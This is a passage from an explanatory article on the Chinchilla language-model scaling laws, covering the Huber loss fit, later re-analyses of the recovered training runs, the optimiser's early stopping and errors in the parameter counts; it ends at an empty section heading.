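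Hoffmann and colleagues described the three sets of predictions as comparable. They attributed the lower projection to a slight bend in the compute frontier and to the Huber penalty, which gave low-compute runs less influence. Besiroglu and colleagues later attributed the lower projection to errors in the fit.

In practice, Hoffmann and colleagues seem to have relied more on the first two approaches. Google's PaLM had 540 billion parameters and was trained on 768 billion tokens. For the same compute budget, they recommended 140 billion parameters and 3 trillion tokens, or about 21 tokens per parameter, in *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training* (2022), a summary for DeepMind's website.

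The three approaches sometimes agree. *How to scale your HEP ML models* (2026) applies all three to models for particle physics and finds exponents close to 0.5 with each.

### Testing the recommendations

Hoffmann and colleagues first ran a small comparison at 10²¹ FLOPs, training one model with 2.80 billion parameters, close to Approach 1's recommendation, and another with 4.74 billion, close to what they understood Kaplan to recommend. Both models had the same depth-to-width ratio, batch size and peak learning rate. The smaller model finished with the lower loss.

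This is only modest evidence, because the Approach 3 formula predicts a gap of 0.015 nats between the two models, less than the 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues estimated for variation between random seeds. The larger model also had fewer than the 7.7 billion parameters that Kaplan's allocation, in the form given earlier, gives for this budget. At that size, the predicted gap would have been 0.043 nats.

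For their main test, Hoffmann and colleagues used Gopher's compute budget to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They chose the top of the 40 to 70 billion range because of the amount of data available and for computational efficiency. Chinchilla had 80 layers, like Gopher, but was half as wide.

| Test | Chinchilla | Gopher |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, perplexity (lower is better) | 7.16 | 7.75 |
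| MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 67.6% | 60.0% |
| BIG-bench, 62 varied tasks | 65.1% | 54.4% |
| RACE-h, reading comprehension | 82.3% | 71.6% |
| LAMBADA, predicting the last word of a passage | 77.4% | 74.5% |

Chinchilla also had a lower loss than Gopher on every part of the Pile, a public collection of varied text. It did worse on only 4 of the 57 MMLU subjects and 4 of the 62 BIG-bench tasks. It also takes about a quarter of the compute to run, because it has a quarter of the parameters.

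The models compared differed in more than their size and amount of training data. Chinchilla used the AdamW optimiser instead of Adam and kept a more precise copy of its parameters during training. In a test on a 680-million-parameter model, these two changes alone lowered the loss. Chinchilla's tokenizer was also slightly different. Hoffmann and colleagues warned that a model trained on four times as much text is more likely to have seen some of the test passages, so they put more weight on MMLU and BIG-bench than on the language-modelling results.

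Chinchilla also used more compute than Gopher. By the 6ND approximation, it used 5.9 × 10²³ FLOPs and Gopher used 5.0 × 10²³, a difference of 17%. Under the fitted formula, training Gopher on 17% more tokens would lower its predicted loss by only 0.009 nats, a fifth of the predicted gap between the two models.

| Model | Model-size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 0.053 | 0.221 | 1.967 |
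| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.085 | 0.142 | 1.921 |
| Approach 3's optimum: 40 billion parameters, 2.4 trillion tokens | 0.103 | 0.122 | 1.918 |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss comes from the data term, so training on more text would lower its loss much more than adding parameters would. Chinchilla's large improvements on many tests are good evidence that Gopher was too big for its compute budget. They are weak evidence on whether the best size was 40 or 70 billion parameters, because the predicted losses of those two models differ by only 0.003 nats. Hoffmann and colleagues had two comparable runs at this scale and none between it and the much smaller runs used for the fits.

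## How the Huber loss discounts outliers and low-compute runs

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed Approach 3's low projection partly to their penalty, the Huber loss, which they said treated the low-compute runs as outliers. Whether that explanation holds depends on how the penalty behaves and how large the residuals are.

### The penalty and its equivalent weights

The statistician Peter Huber proposed the penalty in 1964 for data that contain a few bad measurements. For a residual r and a threshold δ (delta), it is

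- r²/2 if |r| is at most δ
- δ(|r| − δ/2) if |r| is larger than δ.

Both expressions have the same value, δ²/2, and the same slope at the threshold, so the two pieces join smoothly. The derivative is r inside the threshold and either δ or −δ outside it, depending on the sign of r. Its size measures how strongly a run pulls the fitted curve towards itself. Under least squares this pull grows in proportion to the residual, but under the Huber loss it stops growing at δ, so a run with a residual of 500δ pulls no harder than one just outside the threshold.

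A weighted squared penalty can produce the same behaviour. The penalty wr²/2 has the derivative wr, which matches the Huber derivative if the weight w is 1 inside the threshold and δ/|r| outside it. A Huber fit is therefore a weighted least-squares fit whose weights depend on the residuals. Since the weights also affect the curve, one way to find the fit is to recalculate the weights after each fit and refit until the curve stops moving. Barkeshli and colleagues used this procedure for one of their fits to the Chinchilla losses.

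Hoffmann and colleagues applied the penalty to log residuals with δ = 0.001. The table compares this with a threshold 50 times as large.

| Size of log residual | Gap between observed loss and curve | Weight, δ = 0.001 | Weight, δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.002 | 0.2% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 2% | 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.53 | 70% too high | 0.002 | 0.09 |

The last row is realistic, because a few runs in the Chinchilla data that Besiroglu and colleagues recovered had losses up to 70% higher than those of other models with similar compute.

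Fitting a single constant to the five values 0.90, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93 and 1.45 by least squares gives their mean, 1.022, which is higher than four of the five. The Huber loss with δ = 0.001 gives the median, 0.92, because the two values below it and the two above it pull equally hard on the constant. If the last value were 14.5, the mean would rise to 3.63 but the Huber estimate would stay at 0.92. A larger threshold δ gives the outlier more influence. For the original five values, the estimate is 0.94 at δ = 0.1 and equals the mean when δ is above about 0.43.

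The outlier still affects the fit, because without it every constant from 0.911 to 0.919 would fit the other four values equally well. The Huber loss limits the pull of a run with a loss spike to that of any other run outside the threshold. This description is more accurate than saying that the loss effectively ignores such runs, as Song, Zhao and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Theoretical Foundations of Scaling Law in Familial Models*, a study of models that can stop at an intermediate layer.

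### Ordinary noise is larger than the threshold

A log residual of 0.001 is a 0.1% error, or 0.0025 nats at a loss of 2.5. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that loss varies by 0.02 nats between random seeds, which is eight times as large, a log residual of 0.008. If the noise follows a normal distribution with that standard deviation, only about 10% of runs would fall within the 0.001 threshold, even if the formula were perfect.

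Actual fits have errors of this size or larger. When Barkeshli and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula to the recovered losses, the mean squared error was 4.77 × 10⁻⁴, a typical error of 0.022. *1-Bit Wonder* (Maskey, Eichenberg and colleagues, 2026), a study of models whose parameters take up only a few bits each, reports a typical error in predicted loss of 0.031 for one number format and 0.039 for the other. At any loss below 4 nats, both errors are more than seven times the paper's threshold.

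With δ = 0.001, nearly every run falls in the outer part of the penalty, δ|r| − δ²/2. The factor δ and the constant δ²/2 are the same for all of these runs, so neither affects which curve fits best. The fit therefore approximately minimizes the sum of the absolute residuals, which makes it close to a least-absolute-deviations fit. Fitting a single constant by least absolute deviations gives the median.

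Hoffmann and colleagues observed that thresholds below 0.001 did not change the predictions. This is because once nearly all the runs have residuals larger than the threshold, lowering it further only rescales the penalty. The exact choice of a small threshold therefore matters little, but this doesn't show whether least absolute deviations is the right choice.

It also makes the fit less precise when the noise is normal and there are no outliers, because the median then needs about 57% more observations than the mean to reach the same precision. Statisticians usually advise setting δ at about 1.35 standard deviations of the noise, which keeps about 95% of the efficiency of least squares and still limits the influence of extreme points. For seed noise of 0.008, δ would be about 0.011.

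### What the Chinchilla paper says about low-compute runs

Hoffmann and colleagues used the Huber loss because they found robustness to outliers important for predicting held-out runs, which were excluded from the fit. They chose a small threshold, δ, because larger values made the formula overfit the low-compute runs and predict larger held-out runs poorly. They don't report the errors for the other thresholds, so the size of this effect is unknown.

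"Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" reports that runs at or below 10²¹ FLOPs had larger residuals than runs with more compute. It describes the Huber-loss fit as "automatically considering the low-computational budget points as outliers", and so giving more weight to the higher-compute runs.

The formula in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper adds up the penalties of all the runs, while Besiroglu and colleagues report that the fit actually minimized the average penalty. Neither version includes a factor that depends on compute. A low-compute run is discounted only if its residual is large, and one close to the curve keeps its full weight. Covert, Ji and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Scaling Laws for the Value of Individual Data Points in Machine Learning* that Hoffmann and colleagues used a Huber loss and downweighted points in the low-compute regime, which makes the discount sound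 like a separate step.

The comparison of residuals can also mislead, because it uses squared differences in loss, while the fit uses differences in log loss. By the Chinchilla formula, the lowest achievable loss is 3.02 nats at the smallest of the nine budgets and 2.20 at the largest. A 1% error at these two budgets gives squared differences of 0.00091 and 0.00048, so the low-compute residual is almost twice as large even though the fit penalizes both errors equally. The Huber loss discounts the low-compute runs only if their relative errors are also larger, and the paper does not report relative errors.

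### Outliers that may be the majority

Eight of the nine compute budgets in Approach 2 are at or below 10²¹ FLOPs. At the top of that range, Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with several billion parameters. If most of the runs are low-compute by this definition, calling them outliers is odd, because an outlier normally departs from the pattern that the other data follow.

A least-absolute-deviations fit tends to follow the majority of runs, so whether the low-compute runs imply similar constants also matters for the fit. In both of the invented datasets below, three high-compute runs imply a constant of 0.95 and six low-compute runs imply other values. Those other values are close together in the first dataset and scattered in the second.

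| Values from the six cheap runs | Least squares | Huber, δ = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 six times | 0.983 | 1.00 |
| 0.86, 0.91, 0.97, 1.05, 1.12, 1.20 | 0.996 | 0.95 |

The Huber estimate falls close to the high-compute runs when the low-compute runs are scattered, as Hoffmann and colleagues describe. But if the low-compute runs agree with one another, the estimate falls close to them instead, and is further from the high-compute runs than the least-squares estimate. A real scaling law has several adjustable parameters, so its curve can pass close to both groups, but the same problem remains wherever the formula is not flexible enough to fit both. The Chinchilla paper's explanation therefore holds only if the high-compute runs lie close to a single curve and the low-compute runs scatter around it.

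Because the threshold is so small, nearly every run has equal influence on the fit, so the number of runs at each scale acts as a weighting. Training 50 more models at 10¹⁹ FLOPs would give that budget more influence, even if nobody intended it to matter more.

Some later papers repeat the argument in settings where it hardly applies. Song and colleagues, for example, chose δ = 0.001 and report, in nearly the same words as the Chinchilla paper, that larger values of δ overfit lower-compute runs and predict held-out larger runs poorly. Their budgets range from 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs, so all of their runs are low-compute by the Chinchilla paper's boundary.

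### Noise or a formula that doesn't fit

A run can lie far from the curve because training went wrong, for example because the loss spiked or the learning rate was a poor fit for that model size. A penalty that limits the run's influence then makes sense, because the run carries little information about the trend. If such errors are equally common in both directions, they also largely cancel out.

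A run can also lie far from the curve because the formula is wrong at that scale. Calling such a run an outlier is misleading, because the measurement is accurate. Repeating the run with another seed would give nearly the same loss, and neighbouring runs would miss the curve in the same direction. Limiting the influence of these runs may still improve predictions at large scale, where the formula might fit better, but it makes the fit worse for small models and hides evidence that the formula needs changing.

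A residual's size doesn't show which of the two cases applies, but its sign and repeated runs with different seeds can help. Hoffmann and colleagues don't report whether the low-compute residuals were mostly positive or negative.

Barkeshli and colleagues' work on the recovered losses suggests that part of the misfit is systematic. They fitted a separate curve of loss against data for each model size, which reduced the mean squared error from 4.77 × 10⁻⁴ to 7.76 × 10⁻⁵. Some improvement was inevitable because separate curves have many more adjustable numbers. But Barkeshli and colleagues also fitted two flexible methods, a small neural network and a kernel regression, to 80% of the runs and tested them on the other 20%. Over 20 random splits, the average error on the held-out runs was almost half that of the Chinchilla formula, which suggests that the flexible methods captured a pattern the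 formula misses.

The exponent for data also changed with model size. Most of the separate curves had exponents between 0.3 and 0.6, whereas the Chinchilla formula requires a single value. Barkeshli and colleagues warn that the fitted values depended noticeably on the range of runs included, and that their confidence intervals don't account for this. The random splits test predictions only within the range of the data, so they don't show that the flexible methods would extrapolate better.

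### How a curved frontier lowers the projected model size

As part of their explanation, Hoffmann and colleagues report what they call negative curvature in the compute frontier, meaning that the best model size grows more slowly at high compute than at low compute. They fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the frontier points and found that very small models led to different projections from larger ones. They left the curvature out of their main analysis but noted that even smaller models might be optimal at large compute budgets.

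Under the Chinchilla formula, the loss floor bends the line for loss against compute on log-log axes, but the best model size is still an exact power law in compute, so its line is straight. If the true relationship between compute and the best model size bends, the formula must be wrong at some compute budgets.

Suppose the best model has 300 million parameters at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 1 billion at 10²⁰, 3 billion at 10²¹ and 8.1 billion at 10²². The growth factor for each tenfold increase in compute falls by 10% each time, from 3.33 to 3.0 to 2.7. The projection to 10²⁴ FLOPs therefore depends heavily on which points the fitted line follows most closely.

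| Projection to 10²⁴ FLOPs | Exponent | Best model size |
|---|---|---|
| Line through the two lowest budgets | 0.52 | 123 billion |
| Line fitted to all four budgets | 0.48 | 77 billion |
| Line through the two highest budgets | 0.43 | 59 billion |
| Same bend continued | Keeps falling | 43 billion |

A penalty that gives more weight to the high-compute runs moves the line from the second row towards the third, which lowers the projected model size. The Huber loss could have made Approach 3's projected size smaller in this way than those of Approaches 1 and 2, whose power-law fits spread their weight across the whole compute range. In this example, the smaller projection would also be closer to the truth.

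The Huber loss and a curved frontier could together produce a low projection, but they don't seem to have caused this one. Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the recovered runs with the same formula, penalty and threshold, and got an exponent of 0.51 for model size, with a standard error of 0.02. That agrees with Approaches 1 and 2 and gives about 20 tokens per parameter. If the Huber loss and a curved frontier had caused the low projection, the refit should have reproduced it. Besiroglu and colleagues blame an optimiser that stopped too early. They recovered only 240 usable runs out of more than 400, and their refit doesn't show that the frontier is straight, but it does show that the Huber loss needn't produce a low projection.

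### Other ways to handle low-compute runs

Researchers who want high-compute runs to count for more can multiply each run's penalty by a weight chosen before fitting, which could, for example, halve with each tenfold drop in compute. Choosing the weights is as arbitrary as choosing the Huber threshold, but readers can see the choice and try another. The weights also don't depend on how close the low-compute runs lie to the curve.

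A cruder way to discount runs is to drop them, as some of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed did with their smallest models. Sagawa and Kojima (2026), in *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, trained models on text descriptions of molecules and left out the runs on 0.7 and 1.3 billion tokens. The loss was still falling noticeably when these runs ended, and including them made the fit unstable. The remaining 21 runs gave a data exponent of 1.70, far above the theoretical limit of 0.5 that Hoffmann and colleagues cite. Sagawa and Kojima don't claim that their exponents hold more generally. The data term of the Chinchilla formula is supposed to describe unfinished training, so the instability may reflect a problem with the formula as much as with the runs.

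If low-compute runs are only noisier, a fit can estimate how the noise changes with scale and allow larger errors where the noise is greater. Covert and colleagues did this for a different scaling law. They suggest it as an alternative to the Huber loss and say they had not seen it in the scaling-law literature. It would not correct a wrong formula, because the fit could treat the formula's systematic error at small scale as noise.

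A different formula addresses that problem directly. Bryant and Liu (2026), in *Practical Scaling Laws*, add the ceiling that the Chinchilla formula lacks, the loss from random guessing. For a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it is ln 32,000, or 10.37 nats. Their version is

L = E + (L₀ − E) × h / (1 + h), with h = a/N^α + b/T^β + cN^γ/D^η,

where L₀ is the ceiling, T is the number of tokens processed and D is the number of distinct tokens. The last term of h describes overfitting.

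When h is small, h/(1 + h) is close to h, so without the overfitting term the formula is nearly the same as Chinchilla's. With a floor of 1.8 nats and h = 0.05, the loss is 2.21 nats, compared with 2.23 if the formula used h instead of h/(1 + h). With h = 0.3, the two values are 3.78 and 4.37. The ceiling therefore matters mostly for high-loss runs, which are the most likely to look like outliers under the Chinchilla formula.

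However, the ceiling doesn't change the best model size for a given amount of compute, because the split of compute that gives the lowest h also gives the lowest h/(1 + h). With only the first two terms, the best size would still follow a power law in compute, and only the overfitting term can make it deviate.

Bryant and Liu tested several formulas on the Chinchilla data by fitting them to the lower-compute runs and predicting the 10% that used the most compute. The additive Chinchilla formula had a typical log error of 0.023, or 2.3%, and their own formula had the lowest error of those compared. They used the same penalty and threshold for every formula, so the improvement comes from the formula. Their formula has eight fitted numbers instead of five, and the Chinchilla runs don't determine them well. The 95% range for the floor E is 0.42 to 1.88 nats.

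### How later papers set the threshold

Most of these recent papers kept Hoffmann and colleagues' threshold of δ = 0.001. Mlodozeniec and Frei use the Huber loss on log residuals with this threshold as one of two standard examples of a fitting penalty, along with squared error. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) also uses it, and refits the law to 1,000 resampled sets of runs to estimate the fit's uncertainty. Since every refit has the same threshold, the resulting ranges don't include the uncertainty from the choice of threshold. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025), which predicts benchmark scores, uses the Huber loss for some formulas and least squares for others, partly because least squares has no threshold to tune.

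| Work | Threshold | Basis for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.001 | Larger values predicted large runs poorly |
| Song and colleagues | 0.001 | Same reason |
| Maskey and colleagues | 0.001 | Outliers, and noise that varies between runs |
| Sagawa and Kojima | 0.001 | Best R² among values from 0.01 to 0.000001 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues, joint fits | 0.001 | To match earlier work |
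| Barkeshli and colleagues, one-variable fits | Varies | Spread of the losses |
| Bryant and Liu | 0.05 | Limits extreme residuals, close to least squares otherwise |

Only Sagawa and Kojima in the table describe a systematic search. Their criterion was R², which measures how much of the variation in the losses the curve explains. Because R² uses squared errors, it favours fits that resemble least squares, and they don't report testing it on larger held-out runs. A good R² therefore doesn't address Hoffmann and colleagues' reason for a small threshold.

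For curves with one variable, Barkeshli and colleagues set the Huber threshold δ from the data. They take the median distance of the losses from their median and multiply it by 1.48. This would give the standard deviation of the noise if the losses differed only through normal noise. But losses in a scaling study differ mainly because the models differ in scale, so δ is usually much larger than the noise. For four runs with losses of 3.50, 2.91, 2.50 and 2.21, δ would be 0.52 nats. No reasonable curve would miss any of those runs by that much, so the fit would be ordinary least squares. Barkeshli and colleagues acknowledge that the fit reduces to least squares when the noise is small.

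Bryant and Liu's threshold of 0.05 is the closest to the original purpose of the Huber loss. A run that misses the curve by 1% or 2% keeps its full weight, while one that misses by 70% gets a weight of 0.09. With a threshold of δ = 0.001, even a 1% miss gets a weight of only 0.1, although two runs of the same model often differ by that much.

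## Re-analyses of the published Chinchilla data

Hoffmann and colleagues plotted their runs' losses in a figure in their paper but did not publish a table of them. Besiroglu and colleagues, then at the research organisation Epoch AI, recovered the runs from that figure and refitted the Approach 3 formula.

The fitted values matter because the formula predicts the loss for any model size and amount of data, while Approaches 1 and 2 describe only compute-optimal models. A developer with many users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer than is compute-optimal, because it costs less to run. The formula shows how much that choice raises the loss. In a summary of their work, Besiroglu and colleagues list other researchers who had relied on the original values, for example to weigh training costs against running costs or to argue that developers might run out of text. Epoch AI had also used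 them in its estimates.

### Recovering 245 runs from a figure

The figure is a scatter plot of training compute against model size, with colour showing the loss. The paper's PDF stores the figure as drawing instructions, which include the coordinates and colour of every point. Besiroglu and colleagues converted the page to a text-based graphics format, read off these values and translated them into compute, model size and loss for 245 runs. Hoffmann and colleagues report training over 400 models, and Besiroglu and colleagues treat the 245 as a subset, but Li and colleagues understand the figure to show every model trained for the paper.

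The losses are approximate because the colour scale has only 256 colours, spread logarithmically from 2.00 to 5.00 nats. Neighbouring colours represent losses 0.36% apart, or about 0.009 nats at a loss of 2.5. Rounding to the nearest colour can change a log residual by up to 0.0018, which is nearly twice the Huber threshold of 0.001 but about a quarter of the seed noise that Kaplan and colleagues estimated.

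Model sizes were harder to read because the axis has labels but no tick marks. Besiroglu and colleagues assumed that the middle of each label marks its value. As a check, Derek Jones (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling: A replication using the pdf*, extracted the points directly from the PDF. His compute values agreed with theirs to five decimal places, but his model sizes differed by about 10%. He attributed the difference to a misjudged label height and refitted the formula with corrected sizes. The constant A rose from 514.0 to 548.5, and the other values barely changed.

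The correction now looks unnecessary. It assumed that a dashed line labelled 40B lies at exactly 40 billion parameters. After Besiroglu questioned this, Jones compared the line with another panel of the figure and concluded that it lies at 39.554 billion, which is enough to explain the 10% difference. The coordinates that Besiroglu and colleagues used give the same answer. In those coordinates, 100 billion parameters is at a height of 26.872 and 100 million is at 319.125, so each factor of ten spans 97.418 units. The dashed line is at 66.113, which is 39.241 units, or 0.403 factors of ten, from the 100 billion mark. This puts the line at 39.55 billion parameters.

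### The refitted law

Besiroglu and colleagues excluded five extreme runs and fitted the other 240 using the Chinchilla paper's formula, penalty, threshold and grid of starting values. The original values below are unrounded.

| Quantity | Original value | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α (model size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
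| B | 410.7 | 2,085.43 | 1,293.23 |
| β (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

The fivefold change in B means little on its own, because B is the size of the data term for a model trained on a single token, far from any real run. At 30 billion tokens, raising β by 0.02 shrinks the data term by 38%, and B has to rise by 62% to compensate. This is why B has a large standard error while the predicted losses do not. When the parameters are tested one at a time, only E and β differ significantly from the original values.

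The optimum for Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ FLOPs follows from the formulas given earlier. With the refitted values,

- G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2,085.43))^(1/0.7136) = 0.120
- N = 0.120 × (9.6 × 10²²)^0.5126 = 72 billion parameters
- D = 9.6 × 10²² / N = 1.3 trillion tokens.

| Fitted values | Best model size at Gopher's budget | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Tokens per parameter at 10²⁶ FLOPs |
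|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 | 93 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 16 |
| Barkeshli and colleagues | 73 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 | 15 |

The refit puts the best model size very close to Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters. Barkeshli and colleagues independently fitted the same 240 runs and got nearly the same values, with α = 0.3473 and β = 0.3672. They also fitted a neural network to the losses, which doesn't assume the Chinchilla formula, and found that the best model size grows as C^0.482 and the best amount of data as C^0.504. Near-equal growth therefore doesn't depend on the formula, although all of these results come from the same recovered runs.

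The uncertainty grows quickly when the fit is extrapolated beyond the data. At 10²⁶ FLOPs and above, Besiroglu and colleagues consider anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter consistent with their fit. The original values fall well outside that range.

If the refit is right, following the original values at Gopher's budget would have raised the loss by only 0.003 nats, which about 13% more compute would offset. At 10²⁶ FLOPs, the extra compute needed grows to about 30%. The error is more serious when training a small model on a lot of text. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion training tokens, the original data term is 0.129 nats and the refitted one is 0.066. Doubling the training data would lower the loss by 0.023 nats under the original values but by only 0.015 under the refit, so the original values overestimate the benefit by more than half.

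### The five runs with the least data per parameter

The five runs that Besiroglu and colleagues set aside all used about 10¹⁹ FLOPs and had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, the lowest ratios in the dataset. At that compute, a ratio of 0.4 corresponds to a model with 2 billion parameters trained on 0.8 billion tokens. The five include the runs mentioned earlier, whose losses were up to 70% too high.

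The formula predicts much lower losses than these. With the refitted values, it predicts a loss of 2.93 nats for the best model at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, 3.24 for a model with 0.4 tokens per parameter, and 3.51 for one with 0.1. A loss 70% above the best would be 4.98. That is at the top of the colour scale, where anything above 5 nats would presumably have the same colour, so the true losses could be even higher.

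Besiroglu and colleagues could not explain these losses. Barkeshli and colleagues also dropped the five runs and thought that poor optimisation during training was the likely cause. The formula may also contribute to the gap. Videau and colleagues found that it systematically overestimates the loss in some unbalanced corners of the grid of model sizes and data budgets, and underestimates it in others. However, those errors were only several percent, while the worst of the five runs missed the curve by 40% or more. An interaction between model size and data that the formula leaves out could therefore explain only a small part of the gap. Repeating one of these runs with another seed or learning rate would help to settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

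Keeping the five runs raises the data exponent β from 0.366 to 0.452, E from 1.82 to 1.89, and B to 12,530 with a standard error of 61,650. The Huber loss limits the effect of a large residual, but not that of an unusual ratio of data to parameters. These runs have less data per parameter than any others, so they carry a lot of information about the data term. Even so, the curve barely moves towards them, and its prediction at 0.1 tokens per parameter rises only from 3.51 to 3.72 nats.

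In an appendix, Besiroglu and colleagues conclude that keeping the five excluded runs leaves their main results unchanged. Their criticism of the original fit does hold, because that fit matches the recovered losses poorly with or without those runs. It is less clear that the recommended ratio holds. The appendix gives 0.512 as the exponent for model size, but its own α and β imply 0.567. It also gives an optimum of 25.6 tokens per parameter. The printed values produce that ratio at about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOPs, but at Gopher's budget they give only 6, with a best model size of 123 billion parameters. The standard error on B is so large that the fit to all 245 runs is weak evidence for any ratio. But the agreement with Approaches 1 and 2 depends partly on leaving the five runs out.

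### Rounded exponents

The main text of the Chinchilla paper rounds β from 0.2849 to 0.28. At 100 billion tokens, this multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, or 1.13. For a model with 5 billion parameters, the rounding adds about 0.04 nats to a predicted loss of 2.20, a relative error of 1.8%, which is 18 times the Huber threshold.

Besiroglu and colleagues first compared their refit with the published curve, using the rounded values. The refit had a lower penalty on 90% of the runs. They later used the log likelihood to measure how much of the gap came from rounding. This score is higher when the observed losses are more probable, assuming that the curve is right and the noise has a distribution that matches the Huber loss. On the 240 runs, the score was 562 for the rounded values, 838 for the unrounded values and 880 for the refit.

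Rounding therefore accounts for 87% of the gap. The remaining 42 points are far too many to attribute to chance (p ≈ 10⁻¹⁶). They also matter more for the recommendation, because the unrounded values give 59 tokens per parameter instead of 18. The rounded exponents would give 93.

### Why averaging the penalty stopped the fit early

The rest of the gap came from the optimiser, the program that searches for the values with the lowest penalty. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the Huber loss over the runs instead of adding it up. In principle this makes no difference, because the same values minimise both the average and the sum. For n runs, the average is the sum divided by n, and its slope is the sum's slope divided by n.

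The optimiser improves its values step by step and never lands exactly on the minimum, so it stops once the improvement or the slope falls below a fixed tolerance. Dividing the penalty by 400 also divides every improvement and every slope by 400 but leaves the tolerance unchanged, so the optimiser can stop too early.

For example, SciPy's L-BFGS-B optimiser stops by default when a step lowers a small objective by less than about 2.2 × 10⁻⁹. Suppose the next step would lower the summed penalty of 400 runs by 4 × 10⁻⁷. An optimiser minimising the sum would continue, because the improvement is nearly 200 times the tolerance, but one minimising the average would stop at the same point, because the improvement is only 10⁻⁹.

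The small Huber threshold makes this worse. With δ = 0.001, a run that misses the curve by 1% has a penalty of only about 10⁻⁵, so the average penalty is tiny even when the search is still far from the minimum. B and β can also change together with little effect on the predicted losses, so the optimiser has to move along a long, nearly flat valley where each step reduces the penalty only slightly. Summing the penalties instead of averaging them, multiplying them by a large constant, or tightening the tolerance would each have helped.

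Borgeaud, a lead author on the Chinchilla paper, publicly confirmed this explanation after Besiroglu and colleagues released the first version of their analysis. The recovered data are incomplete and slightly imprecise, so without his confirmation, the missing runs would have remained a possible reason for the different result.

Mlodozeniec and Frei found that standard fits to four published sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla runs, ended with penalties 2% to 180% above the lowest possible value, so correcting the average doesn't guarantee a good fit.

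### Intervals that would need hundreds of thousands of runs

Early stopping also explains why the Chinchilla paper's range for the model-size exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, is so narrow. If the optimiser barely moves from its starting values, every refit gives nearly the same answer, whichever runs are in the sample. The range is then narrow because of the optimiser's tolerance, and it doesn't measure how well the runs determine the exponent.

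Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap. They refitted the formula to 4,000 random samples, each made by drawing 240 times from their 240 runs with repeats allowed. The spread of the results gives a standard error of 0.018 for the exponent. This implies an 80% interval 0.046 wide (2 × 1.28 × 0.018), compared with 0.001 for the 80% interval in the Chinchilla paper.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval 46 times narrower requires 46², or 2,116, times as many runs. Starting from 240 runs, that is about 508,000. Besiroglu and colleagues give 600,000, which rounding the ratio up to 50 would give.

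Neither rounding nor the resampling method comes close to explaining why the published range is 46 times too narrow for a study with between 400 and 500 runs. The ends of the range are rounded to three decimals, so its true width could be almost 0.002, but even that width would need about 130,000 runs. Refitting to random 80% samples also gives a spread only about half the true standard error if the samples contain no repeats.

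### Errors in the parameter counts

Schaeffer and colleagues tested a different weakness of the published data. The published parameter counts differ from those given by a standard formula by 7.4% on average. A formula with five attention matrices per layer instead of the usual four reproduces 44 of the 50 published counts, but the Chinchilla paper doesn't specify which counts went into the fits. Schaeffer and colleagues refitted the law with each of the three sets of counts, using the code from Besiroglu and colleagues. The best ratio of tokens to parameters stayed near 20 with all three. It fell by 1.2 for every tenfold increase in compute with the published counts, and by 0.6 with the standard formula.

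They then distorted the counts on purpose, in four ways, to see how large an error would have changed the recommendation.

| Distortion of N | Main effect on the fit | Effect on the best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply every count by the same factor | A changes, α does not | Level shifts, trend stays flat |
| Add the same number to every count | α changes from 0.20 to 0.48 across the range tested | Trend tilts |
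| Stretch or compress the range of sizes | α changes in inverse proportion to the stretch | Trend tilts |
| Add random noise to each count | Uncertainty grows, α falls slightly | Level rises, intervals widen |

Multiplying every parameter count by the same factor does little harm because the formula's coefficients can compensate. If every count is c times too large, replacing A with A × c^α gives exactly the same predictions. Under the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, doubling all the counts would lower the best ratio at Gopher's compute budget from 18 tokens per parameter to about 9, but the ratio would still change with compute at the same slow rate.

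A constant added to every parameter count can't be absorbed in this way, since it matters far more for small models. Adding 40 million parameters nearly doubles the smallest Chinchilla model, which has 42 million by the standard formula, but increases a 10-billion-parameter model by only 0.4%. This shrinks the relative differences in size among the small models, so loss appears to fall faster with size and α rises to 0.48. With β unchanged, the optimal ratio of training tokens to parameters would grow by about 37% for each tenfold increase in compute. Subtracting 40 million lowers α to 0.20, and the ratio would fall by about half for each tenfold increase. Leaving out embedding parameters is roughly an error of this kind, although the embedding table grows with the width of the model.

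Stretching the range of model sizes has a similar effect. Schaeffer and colleagues raised each model's size, relative to the geometric mean of all the sizes, to a power s, and showed that this changes α to α/s. By that rule, with s = 1.1, the best ratio of tokens to parameters would fall by 15% per tenfold increase in compute instead of 6%. Extrapolated over a 1,000-fold increase, it would fall by 40% instead of 16%.

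Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that practitioners can still rely on the Chinchilla recommendation. Their tests support this for parameter counts, because the real ambiguity in the counts, up to 15%, behaves mostly like a constant factor. But every refit uses the same recovered losses and the same formula, so the tests can't reveal an error in either. The fits are most sensitive to errors that affect small and large models differently, and a poor learning rate for the smallest models could bias the fits in the same way even if the parameter counts were correct.

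### How much the fitting choices matter

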